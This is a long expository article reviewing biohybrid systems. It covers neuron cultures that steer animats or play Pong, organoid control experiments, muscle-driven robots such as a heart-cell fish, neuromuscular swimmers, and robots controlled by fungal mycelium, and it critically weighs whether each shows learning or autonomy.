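In Shahaf and Marom's procedure, the computer only had to stop the pulses at the right time. Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008) gave it a larger role in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*. They trained cultures of cortical neurons to move an animat in a chosen direction, using a program that searched for effective stimulation during training. Bakkum had described the method in his thesis the year before.

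Every six seconds, the program sent a test pulse to the same electrode and recorded the spikes over the next 100 milliseconds. It then calculated their "centre of activity":

centre of activity = sum of (spikes at each electrode × that electrode's position) / total spikes

The centre of activity is calculated like a centre of mass. If an electrode 0.6 millimetres left of the middle records 30 spikes and one 0.6 millimetres right of it records 10, the centre of activity is 0.3 millimetres to the left. A fixed conversion corrected for the uneven spread of neurons in each dish and turned the result into a small movement of the animat.

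If the movement was within 30 degrees of the desired direction, the program delivered background pulses in a shuffled order. Otherwise it chose a training pattern from a pool of 100. Each pattern was a sequence of six pulses, 10 milliseconds apart, and the program repeated the chosen one for a few seconds before the next test. The shuffled pulses kept the amount of stimulation about the same, so that a change in movement would be more likely to reflect a change in the network's connections.

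The program also learned which patterns worked. It multiplied a pattern's probability of selection by 1.5 when the pattern improved the movement and by 0.5 when it made the movement worse, then rescaled all the probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. Each pattern started at 1 percent, so a single success raised it to about 1.5 percent. A pattern that succeeded twelve times in a row would reach the 50 percent limit that Bakkum set. He also set a minimum of 0.2 percent, which kept every pattern available in case the culture changed.

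So part of the learning certainly took place in the computer. There is also good evidence that the tissue changed. According to Bakkum, cultures reached the desired activity within tens of minutes and later needed fewer training pulses for the same result. After two hours of training, the change in the network stayed significantly above baseline for 80 minutes. When he replayed a training sequence without regard to the culture's activity, it produced neither the desired movement nor a measurable lasting change.

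The replay result is strong evidence that feedback mattered, but it doesn't show that the culture could have learned without a program searching for effective patterns. Bakkum found that training needed different patterns at different times. A recorded sequence may fail because the network is no longer in the state for which the program chose each pattern. The most natural reading is that the program found patterns that changed the culture, which then retained the changes.

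The same group examined this division of labour in a simulated network, where researchers can inspect every synapse. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* reports that changes in the network, not only in the training program, were responsible for successful learning. It also reports that different sets of synaptic strengths could produce the same behaviour. In a living culture, then, there may be no single connection that accounts for what the network learned.

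### Neurons playing Pong

DishBrain, which Kagan and colleagues described in the journal *Neuron* in 2022, is the best-known experiment of this kind. Researchers at Cortical Labs and several universities grew mouse or human cortical neurons on a dense electrode array and connected them to a version of the video game Pong with one paddle and no opponent. Pulses at eight electrodes represented the ball's position, with the choice of electrode indicating the ball's height and the pulse rate indicating its distance from the paddle. Firing in areas the researchers had assigned to "up" and "down" moved the paddle.

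Each time the paddle hit the ball, the culture received the same train of pulses, at 100 a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times. Kagan and colleagues based this design on the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act in ways that make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should hit the ball more often over time, because hitting it leads to predictable stimulation.

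Kagan and colleagues analysed about 400 sessions, including controls, and compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute game with the rest. Cultures that received the full feedback had longer rallies later in the game. The practical effect was small, since an average rally still lasted only a hit or two. Cultures that moved the paddle without any information about the ball didn't show the same improvement, and neither did arrays with no cells. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the feedback with silence, or let the ball carry on after a miss without any feedback. The improvement disappeared in both cases.

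These controls are better than those in most earlier robot experiments. They make drift an unlikely explanation, and no part of the program adjusted itself to raise the score. It is less clear that predictability caused the improvement, because the feedback after a miss also had twice the voltage of the feedback after a hit and lasted forty times as long. A replay control like Bakkum's, with the same hits and misses in the feedback but no connection to the current game, would also have helped separate the effect of stimulation from the effect of its timing.

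The improvement also seems to have been short-lived. Kagan and colleagues reported that cultures appeared to relearn the game in each new session. This is compatible with learning, but "learned to play Pong" suggests a more lasting memory. Schottlender and colleagues more cautiously call DishBrain the first clear example of "learning-like adaptation" in a closed loop.

### A robot that reaches its goal without learning

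If the computer disturbs a network after each failure and leaves it alone after each success, the network will tend to stay in states that happen to produce good movements and leave those that don't. Its behaviour would look directed at a goal, although nothing in the tissue had learned how to reach it.

Yada and colleagues built almost exactly this machine in 2021. They used reservoir computing, in which a complicated system produces varied activity and a simple program learns to extract a useful signal from it. Their system was a culture of rat neurons. The program multiplied the activity at each electrode by a weight and added up the results. Training changed the weights but not the culture.

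Suppose two electrodes record 20 and 10 spikes a second and the program should produce an output of 1. Weights of 0.04 and 0.02 work, since 20 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.02 = 1. If the rates change to 10 and 20, those weights give only 0.8, and the program can correct the error by swapping them. Yada and colleagues turned the culture's irregular spontaneous activity into a steady output using FORCE learning, a method that makes corrections like this very rapidly while the network is running.

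They then connected the output to a small wheeled robot in a maze. A steady signal kept the robot driving straight ahead. When the robot hit an obstacle or pointed away from the goal, the computer gave the culture an electrical pulse. The pulse disturbed the network's activity and therefore its output, which made the robot turn. Once the disturbance had passed, the robot drove straight again. It reached the goal by repeating this process, although the pulses were its only sensory information about the maze.

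The trained weights kept the signal steady, and the computer used the goal's location to determine when to disturb the culture. The neurons supplied activity rich enough for the program to use, and that activity changed when the culture was disturbed. This is a real contribution, but it isn't learning, and Yada and colleagues presented the result as goal-directed behaviour without additional learning.

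The maze experiment doesn't fully explain DishBrain. Disturbance after failure can make a system succeed more often, but unless something in the system changes lastingly, it shouldn't do better in the last fifteen minutes of a game than in the first five. This is why improvement over time is better evidence of learning than a high score or a completed maze. Reviews don't always make this distinction clear. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025) describes cultures that controlled the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft and "could learn to maintain flight stability over time". Before accepting that description, a reader would want to know which settings in the program changed while the flying improved.

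### Organoids and commercial neuron chips

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested whether brain organoids could solve a standard control engineering problem, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* describes the simulated version, in which each attempt ended when the pole tipped past a set angle. The researchers gave organoids no feedback, random feedback, or feedback that adapted to past performance.

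In the adaptive condition, the computer compared average performance over five attempts with the average over the latest 20. If performance had fallen, the organoid received a short burst of high-frequency stimulation. An algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate, favouring patterns that had come before an improvement. Most of the organoids balanced the pole better with this adaptive feedback than with random feedback or none.

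The random condition makes it unlikely that bursts of stimulation help regardless of their target. But the design has the same ambiguity as the 2008 animat, because the algorithm keeps a record of which stimulation works. The algorithm may have caused lasting changes in the organoid, or it may have become better at pushing the organoid briefly into a useful state. A researcher could test this by switching off the algorithm after training and measuring how long the organoid continued to do well.

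Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, offer a useful test for systems in which both the tissue and the AI might be adapting. Activity in the tissue must change something the AI learns from, the AI must influence the tissue, and both must show measurable change that depends on their interaction. The 2008 animat probably passes, if its pattern-choosing program counts as AI. The maze robot fails because only the readout learned. DishBrain fails because its program didn't adapt, although a fixed program makes it easier to credit the neurons with any improvement.

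Commercial platforms now let people without a cell-culture laboratory run such experiments. Schottlender and colleagues list the CL1, a device that Cortical Labs sells, and the Neuroplatform, on which the company FinalSpark offers remote access to living neurons. They also say that the field still lacks well-defined benchmarks. Without these, a company can show neurons taking part in an impressive task without showing how much they add. The CL1 can clearly record from and stimulate neurons. But for a demonstration like the robot dog that Cortical Labs' neurons helped to steer, the persuasive evidence would be the Genoa group's two controls, an array without cells and pulses unrelated to the robot's surroundings, rather than a video of the robot reaching its target.

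Such comparisons are even more clearly needed for MetaBOC, a system that Tianjin University and the Southern University of Science and Technology announced in 2024. The developers said that it used a brain organoid on a chip to make a robot avoid obstacles, follow targets and grasp objects. News stories showed a humanoid robot with pink tissue inside its head, but the pictures illustrated a possible future use, not a working robot. Some of the coverage mentioned a paper by the Tianjin group in the journal *Brain*, but that paper was about using ultrasound to help transplanted organoids integrate with a host brain and didn't test robot control. The announcement is evidence that the group had developed an interface and software for connecting organoids to robots, but it isn't good evidence that an organoid had learned to control one.

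### Did DishBrain show sentience?

The full title of the DishBrain paper says that neurons "learn and exhibit sentience" in a simulated game world. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The paddle's movements didn't show that the cultures felt anything. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many other neuroscientists objected in *Neuron* that the experiment didn't support claims of sentience or intelligence.

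Kagan and colleagues replied in the same journal that they had used the word as they had defined it and hadn't claimed that the cultures were conscious. This answers the charge that they had mistaken a Pong score for evidence of experience, but it doesn't make the word a good choice. Noise-cancelling headphones, which adjust an internal filter in response to sound, would seem to meet the same definition.

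Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, take the authors' side and describe the objection as gatekeeping. They point out that scientists readily say software "learns" but often call a similar process in a slime mould mere "adaptation". They think researchers should apply the same behavioural standards to every system, whatever it's made of. This is a reasonable defence of the word "learn". If a culture meets the standard we use to say that an animal has learned, its lack of a body is a poor reason to use a different word.

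It works less well for "sentience". Rouleau and Levin themselves define sentience as the capacity for subjective experience. Balcı and his colleagues thought readers would assume this meaning, and Kagan and colleagues said they didn't intend it. Rouleau and Levin also say that nobody can measure sentience directly and that researchers have to infer it from behaviour. On their definition, longer rallies would be evidence of sentience only if there were reason to think that this kind of improvement goes together with experience, and the DishBrain experiment wasn't designed to provide one.

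## What do living muscles and nerve-driven muscles add?

When the cultures steered wheeled robots or played Pong, a program read their spikes and drove an electric motor or a simulated paddle. Other biohybrid robots have living muscle in place of the motor, and a few also have living neurons that make the muscle contract. These robots look much more like animals than a dish connected to a pair of wheels. Whether they also work more like animals depends largely on what makes the muscle contract, and when.

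*A swimming robot actuated by living muscle tissue* (Herr and Dennis, 2004) describes an early example that swam using two whole frog muscles. A small on-board computer stimulated the muscles, and the robot could start, stop, swim straight and turn in a circle with a radius of about 400 millimetres. The computer's program determined every stroke. The control was open loop, meaning the computer sent pulses without measuring their effects.

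### Growing muscle on a frame

Most later builders have grown muscle from separate cells. The cells have to line up, because a muscle fibre pulls only along its length, and fibres pointing in different directions would partly cancel each other out. According to *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots*, builders typically grow heart cells as thin films and skeletal muscle as thicker, three-dimensional pieces.

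In *An autonomously swimming biohybrid fish designed with human cardiac biophysics*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) used a gelatin film about 0.2 millimetres thick, with fine parallel grooves on both faces. They coated the film with a protein that cells stick to, then added heart cells to one face and, a day later, to the other. The cells lined up along the grooves and joined into sheets that contract lengthwise.

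Skeletal muscle needs a mould. To make muscle for a crawling robot, Min, Wang and colleagues mixed immature mouse muscle cells with a soft gel and poured the mixture around a 3D-printed frame (*Optogenetic neuromuscular actuation of a miniature electronic biohybrid robot*, 2025). Over three days the tissue shrank into a compact strip. After another five days in a different culture fluid, the cells had formed long fibres that could contract.

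Muscle can pull but can't push, so something else has to stretch it again after each contraction. In the simplest robots the frame does this by springing back. The return movement also has to differ from the first one, or the robot will end up where it started.

In 2012, Nawroth and colleagues built a jellyfish-like swimmer with rat heart cells on a thin silicone bell. Electrical pulses made the whole sheet of cells contract at once, according to *Soft Skins With Reversible Thickness Morphing*. The bell closed rapidly and pushed water out behind it, then the silicone sprang open again. *Fabrication of Soft Robotics by Additive Manufacturing* reports that the team used computer simulations and experiments to match the stroke of a real jellyfish.

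A walker has a similar problem with friction. Its muscle is a strip between two legs joined by a flexible beam, so each contraction pulls the legs together and each relaxation lets them spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contraction brings the legs 0.2 millimetres closer. If each leg slides 0.1 millimetres inward and then 0.1 millimetres back out, the robot stays in place. But if the legs have different shapes, the rear leg might slide 0.15 millimetres forward during the contraction while the front leg slips back only 0.05 millimetres. During the relaxation, the front leg might then slide 0.15 millimetres forward while the rear leg slips back 0.05 millimetres. Both legs would have advanced 0.1 millimetres, so at two contractions a second the robot would travel 0.2 millimetres a second. Min and colleagues confirmed with a computer model that their crawler moved in one direction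 because of the uneven shape of its frame.

### Two kinds of muscle

Heart muscle cells beat by themselves and pass electrical pulses directly to their neighbours through tiny pores called gap junctions, so a pulse that starts in one place can spread through the whole sheet. These properties are useful in a robot that only has to flap, but less useful in one that has to move its parts separately or keep still.

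Skeletal fibres don't pass pulses to one another in this way, and they contract only when they receive a signal. An engineer can therefore leave the muscle at rest, trigger a single twitch, or send pulses so quickly that the twitches merge into a steady pull. Heart muscle can't produce a steady pull, because its cells take too long to recover between pulses. Another practical advantage is that skeletal muscle can come from a mouse cell line that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so builders don't have to keep taking cells from newborn animals, as *Synthetic biology as driver for the biologization of materials sciences* points out.

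The same review describes the light-guided ray of 2016, which Park and colleagues made by growing light-sensitive rat heart cells on a rubbery body with a gold skeleton. A flash on both sides made the fins ripple and drove the ray forward, while a flash on one side made it swim in a curve. The researchers steered it through a maze by choosing which side to light. An animal that swims toward a lamp uses its nervous system to turn differences in light into a direction, but the ray had no nervous system and the researchers chose its direction.

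Skeletal-muscle walkers developed in much the same way. Cvetkovic and colleagues paced theirs with electrical pulses in 2014, and in 2016 Raman and colleagues made a walker that responded to light and could also turn. In 2024, Kinjo and colleagues built a two-legged robot that a float held upright in a tank of fluid while the researchers stimulated one leg and then the other. In 2025, Ren and colleagues built a hand 18 centimetres long, which is very large for the field. Thick pieces of cultured muscle tend to die in the middle because nutrients can't reach them, so the group grew thin strips of human muscle and rolled them into bundles. The hand could move its fingers separately and make a scissors gesture.

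| Robot | Living muscle | Signal from outside | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish-like swimmer, 2012 | Rat heart | Electrical pulses through the fluid | Moved for about a week |
| Walker, 2014 | Mouse skeletal | Electrical pulses | 0.16 mm per second |
| Ray, 2016 | Rat heart | Flashes of light | 1.5 mm per second; moved for about a week |
| Walker, 2016 | Mouse skeletal | Flashes of light | 0.31 mm per second, with turning |
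| Two-legged robot, 2024 | Skeletal | Electrical pulses to each leg | 0.09 mm per second; a 90-degree turn in about a minute |
| Hand, 2025 | Human skeletal | Electrical pulses to each muscle | Tired after about 10 minutes and recovered within an hour |

The two walkers were roughly 6 and 14 millimetres long, and the ray was 16. Vice's *Watch an artificial fish made of human heart muscle swim* reports the lifespans of about a week. The hand's muscle really does tire and recover, which makes the hand seem lifelike, but in every one of these robots a person or a device outside the tissue controlled when the muscle contracted.

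*Multi-actuator light-controlled biological robots* describes skeletal muscle in these robots as both the sensor and the actuator, because it receives the stimulation and converts energy into motion. The muscle is a sensor in the sense that its light-sensitive cells detect light, but the light is normally a command and carries no information about the robot's surroundings.

### A fish that keeps its own rhythm

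Lee and colleagues' fish doesn't need a signal from outside. It is 14 millimetres long and weighs 25 milligrams. Only 0.36 milligrams of that is muscle, made up of about 73,000 heart cells grown from human stem cells. The body is made of layers of gelatin and paper, and a plastic fin keeps it afloat and upright. The fish has a sheet of muscle on each side, whereas the ray had one layer of muscle and relied on its skeleton to spring back.

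When the left sheet contracts, it bends the tail to the left and stretches the right sheet. The stretched cells have protein channels in their membranes that open under tension and let charged particles through. If enough channels open, an electrical pulse spreads through the right sheet and makes it contract. The tail swings back, which stretches the left sheet, and the cycle starts again. The two sheets need no electrical connection, because each affects the other by pulling on it. Lee and colleagues took the idea from insects whose flight muscles contract when an opposing muscle stretches them. The heart also has stretch-sensitive channels.

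The researchers tested whether stretching made the two heart sheets alternate, since sheets that beat by themselves might alternate for some other reason. Bigger swings of the tail were more likely to set off the next contraction, as expected if stretching was responsible, and swings of more than about 110 degrees reliably did so. The researchers then treated some fish with the antibiotic streptomycin or the metal gadolinium, both of which block stretch-activated channels. In these fish, the size of a swing no longer predicted whether the other side would contract, as it did in untreated fish, and they swam more slowly.

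The recordings from individual fish are especially convincing. In Lee and colleagues' supplementary data, both sides of one fish beat 3.52 times a second before treatment with gadolinium. Afterwards, one side beat 2.34 times a second and the other 0.98. A second fish also ended up with two unrelated rhythms. Gadolinium hadn't stopped the muscle on either side, but the two sides were no longer coordinated. The samples were small, with five fish on gadolinium and three on streptomycin, and both substances affect more than stretch channels. Still, two different blockers disrupted the alternation, and it's hard to explain that if stretching played no part.

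The fish also has a pacemaker. A single heart cell that fires in the middle of a large sheet may fail to start a beat, because its current drains into the resting cells around it. Lee and colleagues therefore put about 1,700 cells in a small round patch with only one narrow exit to the rest of the muscle. Current reflects off the patch's closed edge, which helps the cells fire together. Their combined current is then strong enough to start a beat in the sheet. A real heart's pacemaker is partly insulated from the surrounding muscle for the same reason.

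To see what this patch did by itself, the researchers taped the fish's muscle to a glass slide so that it couldn't bend. About 60 percent of the contractions then began at the patch. The patch played a smaller role in a freely swimming fish, where it mostly started contractions when the tail was hardly moving, and after that stretching triggered them. Fish with the patch beat more often, and the fastest reached 15 millimetres a second, which is slightly more than one body length a second and about ten times the ray's speed in its maze.

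### Why 108 days of swimming isn't self-maintenance

The fish remained active for 108 days. Vice gives the total as 38 million beats, or about four a second. According to Burrows, in *Biohybrid fish made from human cardiac cells swims like the heart beats*, its contraction size, top speed and muscle coordination all increased during the first month as the cells matured.

The ray used rat cells and a different body, so the second layer of muscle can't be credited with the whole difference between its single week and the fish's 108 days. A fairer comparison is with fish that had muscle on only one side, which deteriorated within the first month, according to SciTechDaily's *Autonomously Swimming Biohybrid Fish Made From Human Cardiac Cells Reveals Insights* (2022). Lee and colleagues suggest that the stretching helps cultured muscle mature. A skeletal-muscle swimmer by Guix and colleagues works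 on a similar principle. Its muscle is attached to a spring-shaped skeleton, so the tissue exercises itself as it matures and becomes stronger, according to *Bioinspired Intelligent Soft Robotics*.

So the fish's movements probably do affect the health of its muscle. This connection is more interesting than anything in the hybrot, whose neurons got no benefit from the turning of its wheels. But the stretch loop only controls when each side contracts, not the sugar supply, temperature or waste removal that determine whether the cells live. Between swimming tests the fish stayed in an incubator, in nutrient fluid that the researchers replaced every four days. If they had stopped replacing it, the loop would have kept triggering contractions until the cells ran short of fuel, and the contractions would have used up the fuel faster.

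A pendulum clock works in a similar way. At each swing, the pendulum releases a gear, and the gear gives the pendulum a small push, so each keeps the other going. This feedback keeps a good rhythm, but it doesn't wind the clock. Unlike the fish, a clock doesn't get stronger with use and its parts aren't alive, but the comparison shows why "self-sustained", Lee and colleagues' term for the swimming, shouldn't be read as "self-maintaining". They don't claim that the fish maintains itself. They present it as possible groundwork for future systems "capable of homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioral control".

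The fish's autonomy is also limited. It can't detect food or obstacles, and its muscle produces a swimming rhythm but doesn't steer.

### Adding neurons

Animals use nerves to direct their movement, so neurons are the obvious thing to add to a muscle-driven robot. In *Neuromuscular actuation of biohybrid motile bots*, Aydin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) envisaged machines whose sensory neurons would detect something in the environment and whose neural circuits would then select a pattern of movement. But neurons must first be able to make a robot's muscle contract, and the group set out to show that they could.

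Their robot was a tiny swimmer with two tails. The researchers placed a cluster of neurons, grown from mouse stem cells, next to a strip of skeletal muscle on a soft frame. The neurons grew fibres toward the muscle and formed neuromuscular junctions with it. Taher Saif, who led the work, said in the University of Illinois' *Researchers build microscopic biohybrid robots propelled by muscles, nerves* that the swimmer "assembled on its own". This is a fair description of the wiring, since nobody had to guide each nerve fibre, but people had designed the frame and put the two tissues side by side. In the neuron-controlled robots with wheels, a programmer had to supply the entire connection between spikes and movement.

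A flash of light made the neurons fire, the muscle contracted, and the tails bent. At this size, water drag matters far more than momentum, so a stiff tail that swung out and back along the same path would return the robot to its starting point. The tails were flexible and took a different shape on the way back, which gave a very small net push. The group's models predicted that a redesigned frame could make the swimmer up to a hundred times faster.

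An earlier swimmer from the same laboratory used heart tissue that beat by itself, and Saif noted that it couldn't sense its environment or make decisions. The 2019 version had neurons, which might one day help with both, but in the experiment whoever operated the light still decided when it moved.

Tetsuka and colleagues' 2024 robot could also steer. It had heart muscle in its fins and neurons connected to that muscle. Tetsuka and Hirano write that two coils on the robot each responded to a different radio frequency, 6.78 or 13.56 megahertz. A transmitter could therefore send pulses to the neurons for one set of fins without stimulating those for the other. By changing the pulses, the researchers controlled the robot's speed and made it turn. It swam at about half a millimetre a second on average and flapped its fins up to twice a second.

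The neurons in this robot passed their signals on through electrical synapses, in which current flows directly from one cell to the next, and these worked for longer than chemical synapses. In one experiment the muscle followed the pulses for more than 150 seconds. Such tissue can beat for months, but the difficult part was getting it to keep following signals from the neurons. Tetsuka and colleagues called the robot's wireless electronic device, rather than its neurons, an "artificial brain". The name seems apt, because the electronics determined which neurons would fire and how often.

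### The crawler and its spontaneous movements

The crawler that Min and colleagues described in 2025 is harder to classify. Its frame measures 7 by 14 millimetres and carries a strip of mouse muscle. Small balls of tissue containing light-sensitive motor neurons sit in a hole in the muscle or in a chamber on each leg. A transmitter wirelessly powers and controls five tiny blue lamps above the neurons. Changing how fast the lamps flash changes the movement. The robots kept working for more than two weeks.

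However, some of them twitched and crawled with the lamps off. Motor neurons can fire spontaneously, and Min and colleagues think a small amount of glutamate in the culture fluid may have made this more likely. Glutamate is a chemical that many neurons use to excite one another. If this is right, the movements came from living neurons without a command from a person, although people had put the glutamate in the fluid.

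The researchers needed to show that the neurons were driving these twitches, since cultured muscle can twitch by itself. They used a dye that lights up when calcium enters a cell and counted about 1.8 flashes a second in the neurons and 2.1 in the muscle. They say the similar rates imply a possible connection, but two tissues could have similar average rates without influencing each other. Stained samples provide separate evidence of a connection, showing nerve fibres reaching into the muscle and clusters of acetylcholine receptors on the muscle's surface.

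The most surprising result was that the muscle could keep contracting for up to 20 minutes after one minute of flashes at two a second. The brief input changed the state of the tissue for much longer than the input lasted, so these neurons did more than relay each flash to the muscle like a wire.

It is less clear what they were doing instead. Sustained bursts of activity are common in networks where neurons excite one another, and they needn't involve learning, as the uncontrolled bursts in dissociated cultures show. The continued movement also didn't depend on anything the robot met while crawling. Min and colleagues hope this kind of work will lead to robots capable of adaptive learning. That would require the activity to change with the results of the robot's movements, and the crawler has no sensor to relay those results to the neurons.

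### Three ways to send a command

Most muscle-driven robots need commands from outside. Tetsuka and Hirano compare the three main wireless methods of delivering them, and none is best in every respect.

| Method | What the device on the robot does | What it can control separately | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Sends pulses straight to the muscle | Usually one field, or one site per receiver | Power drops quickly with distance; an uneven field can overstimulate some of the tissue |
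| Optical | Lights up cells that carry a light-sensitive protein | One to several sites, depending on where the lamps are | Cells need genetic modification; tissue dims the light; lamps produce heat |
| Neuromuscular | Stimulates neurons, which make the muscle contract | Two groups of muscles so far | Junctions have to mature and keep working; the system is more complicated |

Electrical stimulation is the simplest way to make the muscle contract. One wireless device inside a muscle-driven robot could deliver pulses of up to about 9 volts. A newer one covers only 23 square millimetres and delivers between 2 and 6 volts, depending on its distance from the transmitter. Even with perfect pulses, the robot's speed is limited by how quickly its muscle relaxes and its frame springs back.

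The main advantage of controlling muscle through neurons is selectivity. Min and colleagues' crawler combines the optical and neuromuscular methods. Tetsuka and Hirano add that stimulating the neurons may spare the muscle repeated direct stimulation, which could damage it. These are good engineering reasons to include neurons, but they have little to do with making the robot intelligent. In this role, a motor neuron mainly relays signals to the muscle. The crawler's 20 minutes of extra movement would also make precise control harder.

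An animal's motor neurons also carry commands from elsewhere, so relaying signals isn't a defect in itself. A rat's spinal motor neurons receive signals from the brain and from sensors in its muscles and skin. These robots lack the rest of that system. Tetsuka and Hirano say that most current platforms follow preset stimulation schedules in open loop, and that integrated sensing is still limited even in the neuromuscular robots, which have shown control of both speed and steering. The fish is a partial exception because it has a closed loop within its muscle, but that loop doesn't sense the outside world.

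Some of the hardware for a fuller loop exists. *Remote control of muscle-driven miniature robots with battery-free wireless optoelectronics* describes walkers about a centimetre in size that carry their own lights, stimulate several muscles independently and communicate with the operator in real time. According to Northwestern University's *Muscle powered robots have freedom of movement* (2023), future versions could include chemical sensors or biological neurons and respond to toxins or signs of disease. Tetsuka and Hirano warn that joining a brain organoid to the muscle wouldn't be enough, because the organoid's spontaneous activity wouldn't necessarily produce useful movement. Engineers would still have to design the encoding and decoding rules.

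## What does a fungus do when it controls a robot?

A fungus has neither neurons nor muscle, but *Sensorimotor control of robots mediated by electrophysiological measurements of fungal mycelia* (Mishra, Shepherd and colleagues, 2024) describes using one to control two robots. The group, mostly at Cornell University, used king oyster mushroom mycelium, whose microscopic threads, called hyphae, grow at their tips, branch and fuse. One robot was a small four-wheeled wagon with ordinary motors. The other was a soft robot shaped like a starfish, with valves that worked its five legs.

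The team chose a fungus mainly because mycelium needs much less care than cultured neurons or muscle. Anand Kumar Mishra, who led the work, started with a mushroom-growing kit he bought online. Dezeen's *“Biohybrid” robots controlled by mushrooms move in response to light* reports that the team has kept mycelium alive for over a month without changing its nutrients.

### From mycelium to motor

The researchers kept the mycelium in a Petri dish for two to four weeks before building it into a robot, according to Popular Science's *This robot is being controlled by a King oyster mushroom*. They guided it onto a 3D-printed scaffold full of electrodes (Ferrari, 2024, *Watch this fungus control a robot*). An electrode can easily miss the thin threads, but Mishra told Hunt in *Robot controlled by a king oyster mushroom blends living organisms and machines* that the threads wrap around the electrodes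 as they grow.

The voltages are small, typically a couple of millivolts at most in related fungi. Electrical interference from a motor or a slight shake of an electrode can produce an equally large change, and a moving robot causes both. According to Abrams in *Wired with Mushrooms*, Mishra spent nearly three years on this problem. The resulting electrical interface was shielded against vibration and electromagnetic interference, which let the wheeled robot run without a cable.

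According to Tech Briefs, software processes the raw signal, picks out the rhythmic spikes and converts them into a digital command for the motors or valves. Mishra and colleagues modelled this program on central pattern generators, the circuits in an animal's nervous system that produce the rhythm of walking or swimming without rhythmic input. In the robots, positive and negative spikes from the mycelium supply the rhythm, and the program turns it into a gait.

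Suppose the program ignores any spike smaller than 0.1 millivolts and otherwise opens the leg valves for one second per 0.1 millivolts of spike height (these numbers are invented). If the mycelium produces a spike of 0.2 millivolts every ten seconds, the legs bend for two seconds out of every ten. If a bright light raises the spikes to 0.5 millivolts, the legs bend for five seconds out of every ten. If a programmer instead made any spike above 0.4 millivolts close the valves, the same light would stop the robot.

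### Walking, speeding up and being overruled

In one demonstration, the robots walked and rolled in response to the mycelium's spontaneous spikes. Scientific American's *This Is Your Robot Brain on Mushrooms* says that fungi produce a baseline current as they digest sugar, so some of this movement may have reflected the fungus's metabolism. The demonstration showed that the signal was steady enough to drive a machine, but it gave no evidence that the fungus was steering the robots toward a goal.

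In another experiment, the researchers shone ultraviolet light on the mycelium. Its spikes grew larger than at baseline, and the robots moved faster. Ferrari adds that more light gave a stronger signal and more speed. The starfish robot could hop up from a flat position and jitter across the floor, and the wheeled robot could start or stop after exposure.

Robert Shepherd, the senior author, told Hunt that the robot "will move faster or move away from the light". A larger spike indicates only that more light has arrived, which can easily explain why the robot moves faster but not how it moves away, since that requires information about direction. Shepherd and Mishra hope to grow mycelium throughout future robots so that the robots can sense light or chemicals from every side.

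According to Cornell's announcement, the researchers also overrode the mycelium's own signal entirely in another demonstration. Scientific American reports that Mishra tried both using the mycelium's baseline activity and minimizing it. The robot's behaviour therefore depended on which parts of the fungal signal the researchers let through.

None of these demonstrations tested whether the mycelium could learn, and the robots responded only to light. Shepherd described chemical sensing as a future use, although Dezeen reported that both robots can sense soil chemistry in crops and decide when to add fertiliser.

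### A sensor with a rhythm of its own

"Control" could mean two different things here. A living sensor works like the thermometer on a car's dashboard. It changes in a regular way when its surroundings change, and something else decides how to respond. A controller in a stronger sense selects actions because of how they affect its own condition, as a driver does when she pulls into the shade because she is too hot.

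The Cornell results support describing the mycelium as a living sensor that also supplies a rhythm. Mishra told Abrams that the signalling was "independent of the type of locomotion". This was a strength of the design, because the same interface worked for wheels and legs, but it also means the mycelium's activity wasn't adapted to either.

The wheeled robot can stop under ultraviolet light, which keeps its mycelium exposed to the beam. Strong ultraviolet light can damage fungi, and Shepherd says that mushrooms "don't really like light", so stopping would be a poor choice if the fungus were choosing movements for its own benefit. The behavior is easier to explain if a programmer decided how the robot should respond to a large spike.

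A stronger case would require the robot's movements to affect something the fungus needs, such as moisture, and the fungus's signals to change so that the robot found more of it. Even then, a program might be responsible for the robot's success, as one was when a culture of rat neurons "solved" a maze without learning.

In 2006, Soichiro Tsuda and colleagues came closer to this arrangement when they connected a six-legged robot to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*. Slime moulds are not fungi, although biologists once classified them together, and *Physarum* is more closely related to amoebas. It is a single giant cell whose contents flow back and forth in a regular rhythm. The researchers grew it in a six-lobed star, and the rhythm in each lobe set the movement of one leg. When a sensor on the robot detected light, the system shone a lamp on the matching lobe. This changed the lobe's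 rhythm, and the robot tended to head for darker places.

*Physarum* avoids light in nature, so the result of the robot's movement resembled the organism's normal behaviour. When the robot reached a dark corner, less light also fell on the cell. But this happened only because of how the researchers had connected the sensors to the lamps and the lobes to the legs. Someone could have crossed those connections, as the lamprey researchers did to make their robot approach a lamp.

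### What can mycelium sense?

Much of the later work is about sensing rather than steering. In *Towards fungal sensing skin*, Adamatzky, Gandia and Chiolerio (2021) had already proposed covering soft robots with sheets of living mycelium, after showing that such a sheet reacts differently to a weight, its removal, and a light going on or off. Zeng, Porterfield and Kaur (2026) report the most detailed measurements so far in a Purdue University preprint, *Mycoponically Integrated Network Device for Multimodal Sensing with Living Mycelial Networks*. They describe earlier results, including the Cornell group's, as mostly qualitative links between a stimulus and a voltage pattern.

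Zeng and colleagues grew blue oyster mycelium, a close relative of the king oyster, on a porous ceramic tube with four pairs of electrodes around it. They exposed it to 14 stimuli, 30 times each. Some of the averages were:

| Stimulus | Largest change in voltage (mV) | Time for the response to fall to about a third (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Spores of a maize disease | 0.93 | 81 |
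| Ultraviolet light, UVC | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| White light | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| Ultraviolet light, UVB | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Touch | 0.06 | 4.7 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.025 | 27 |

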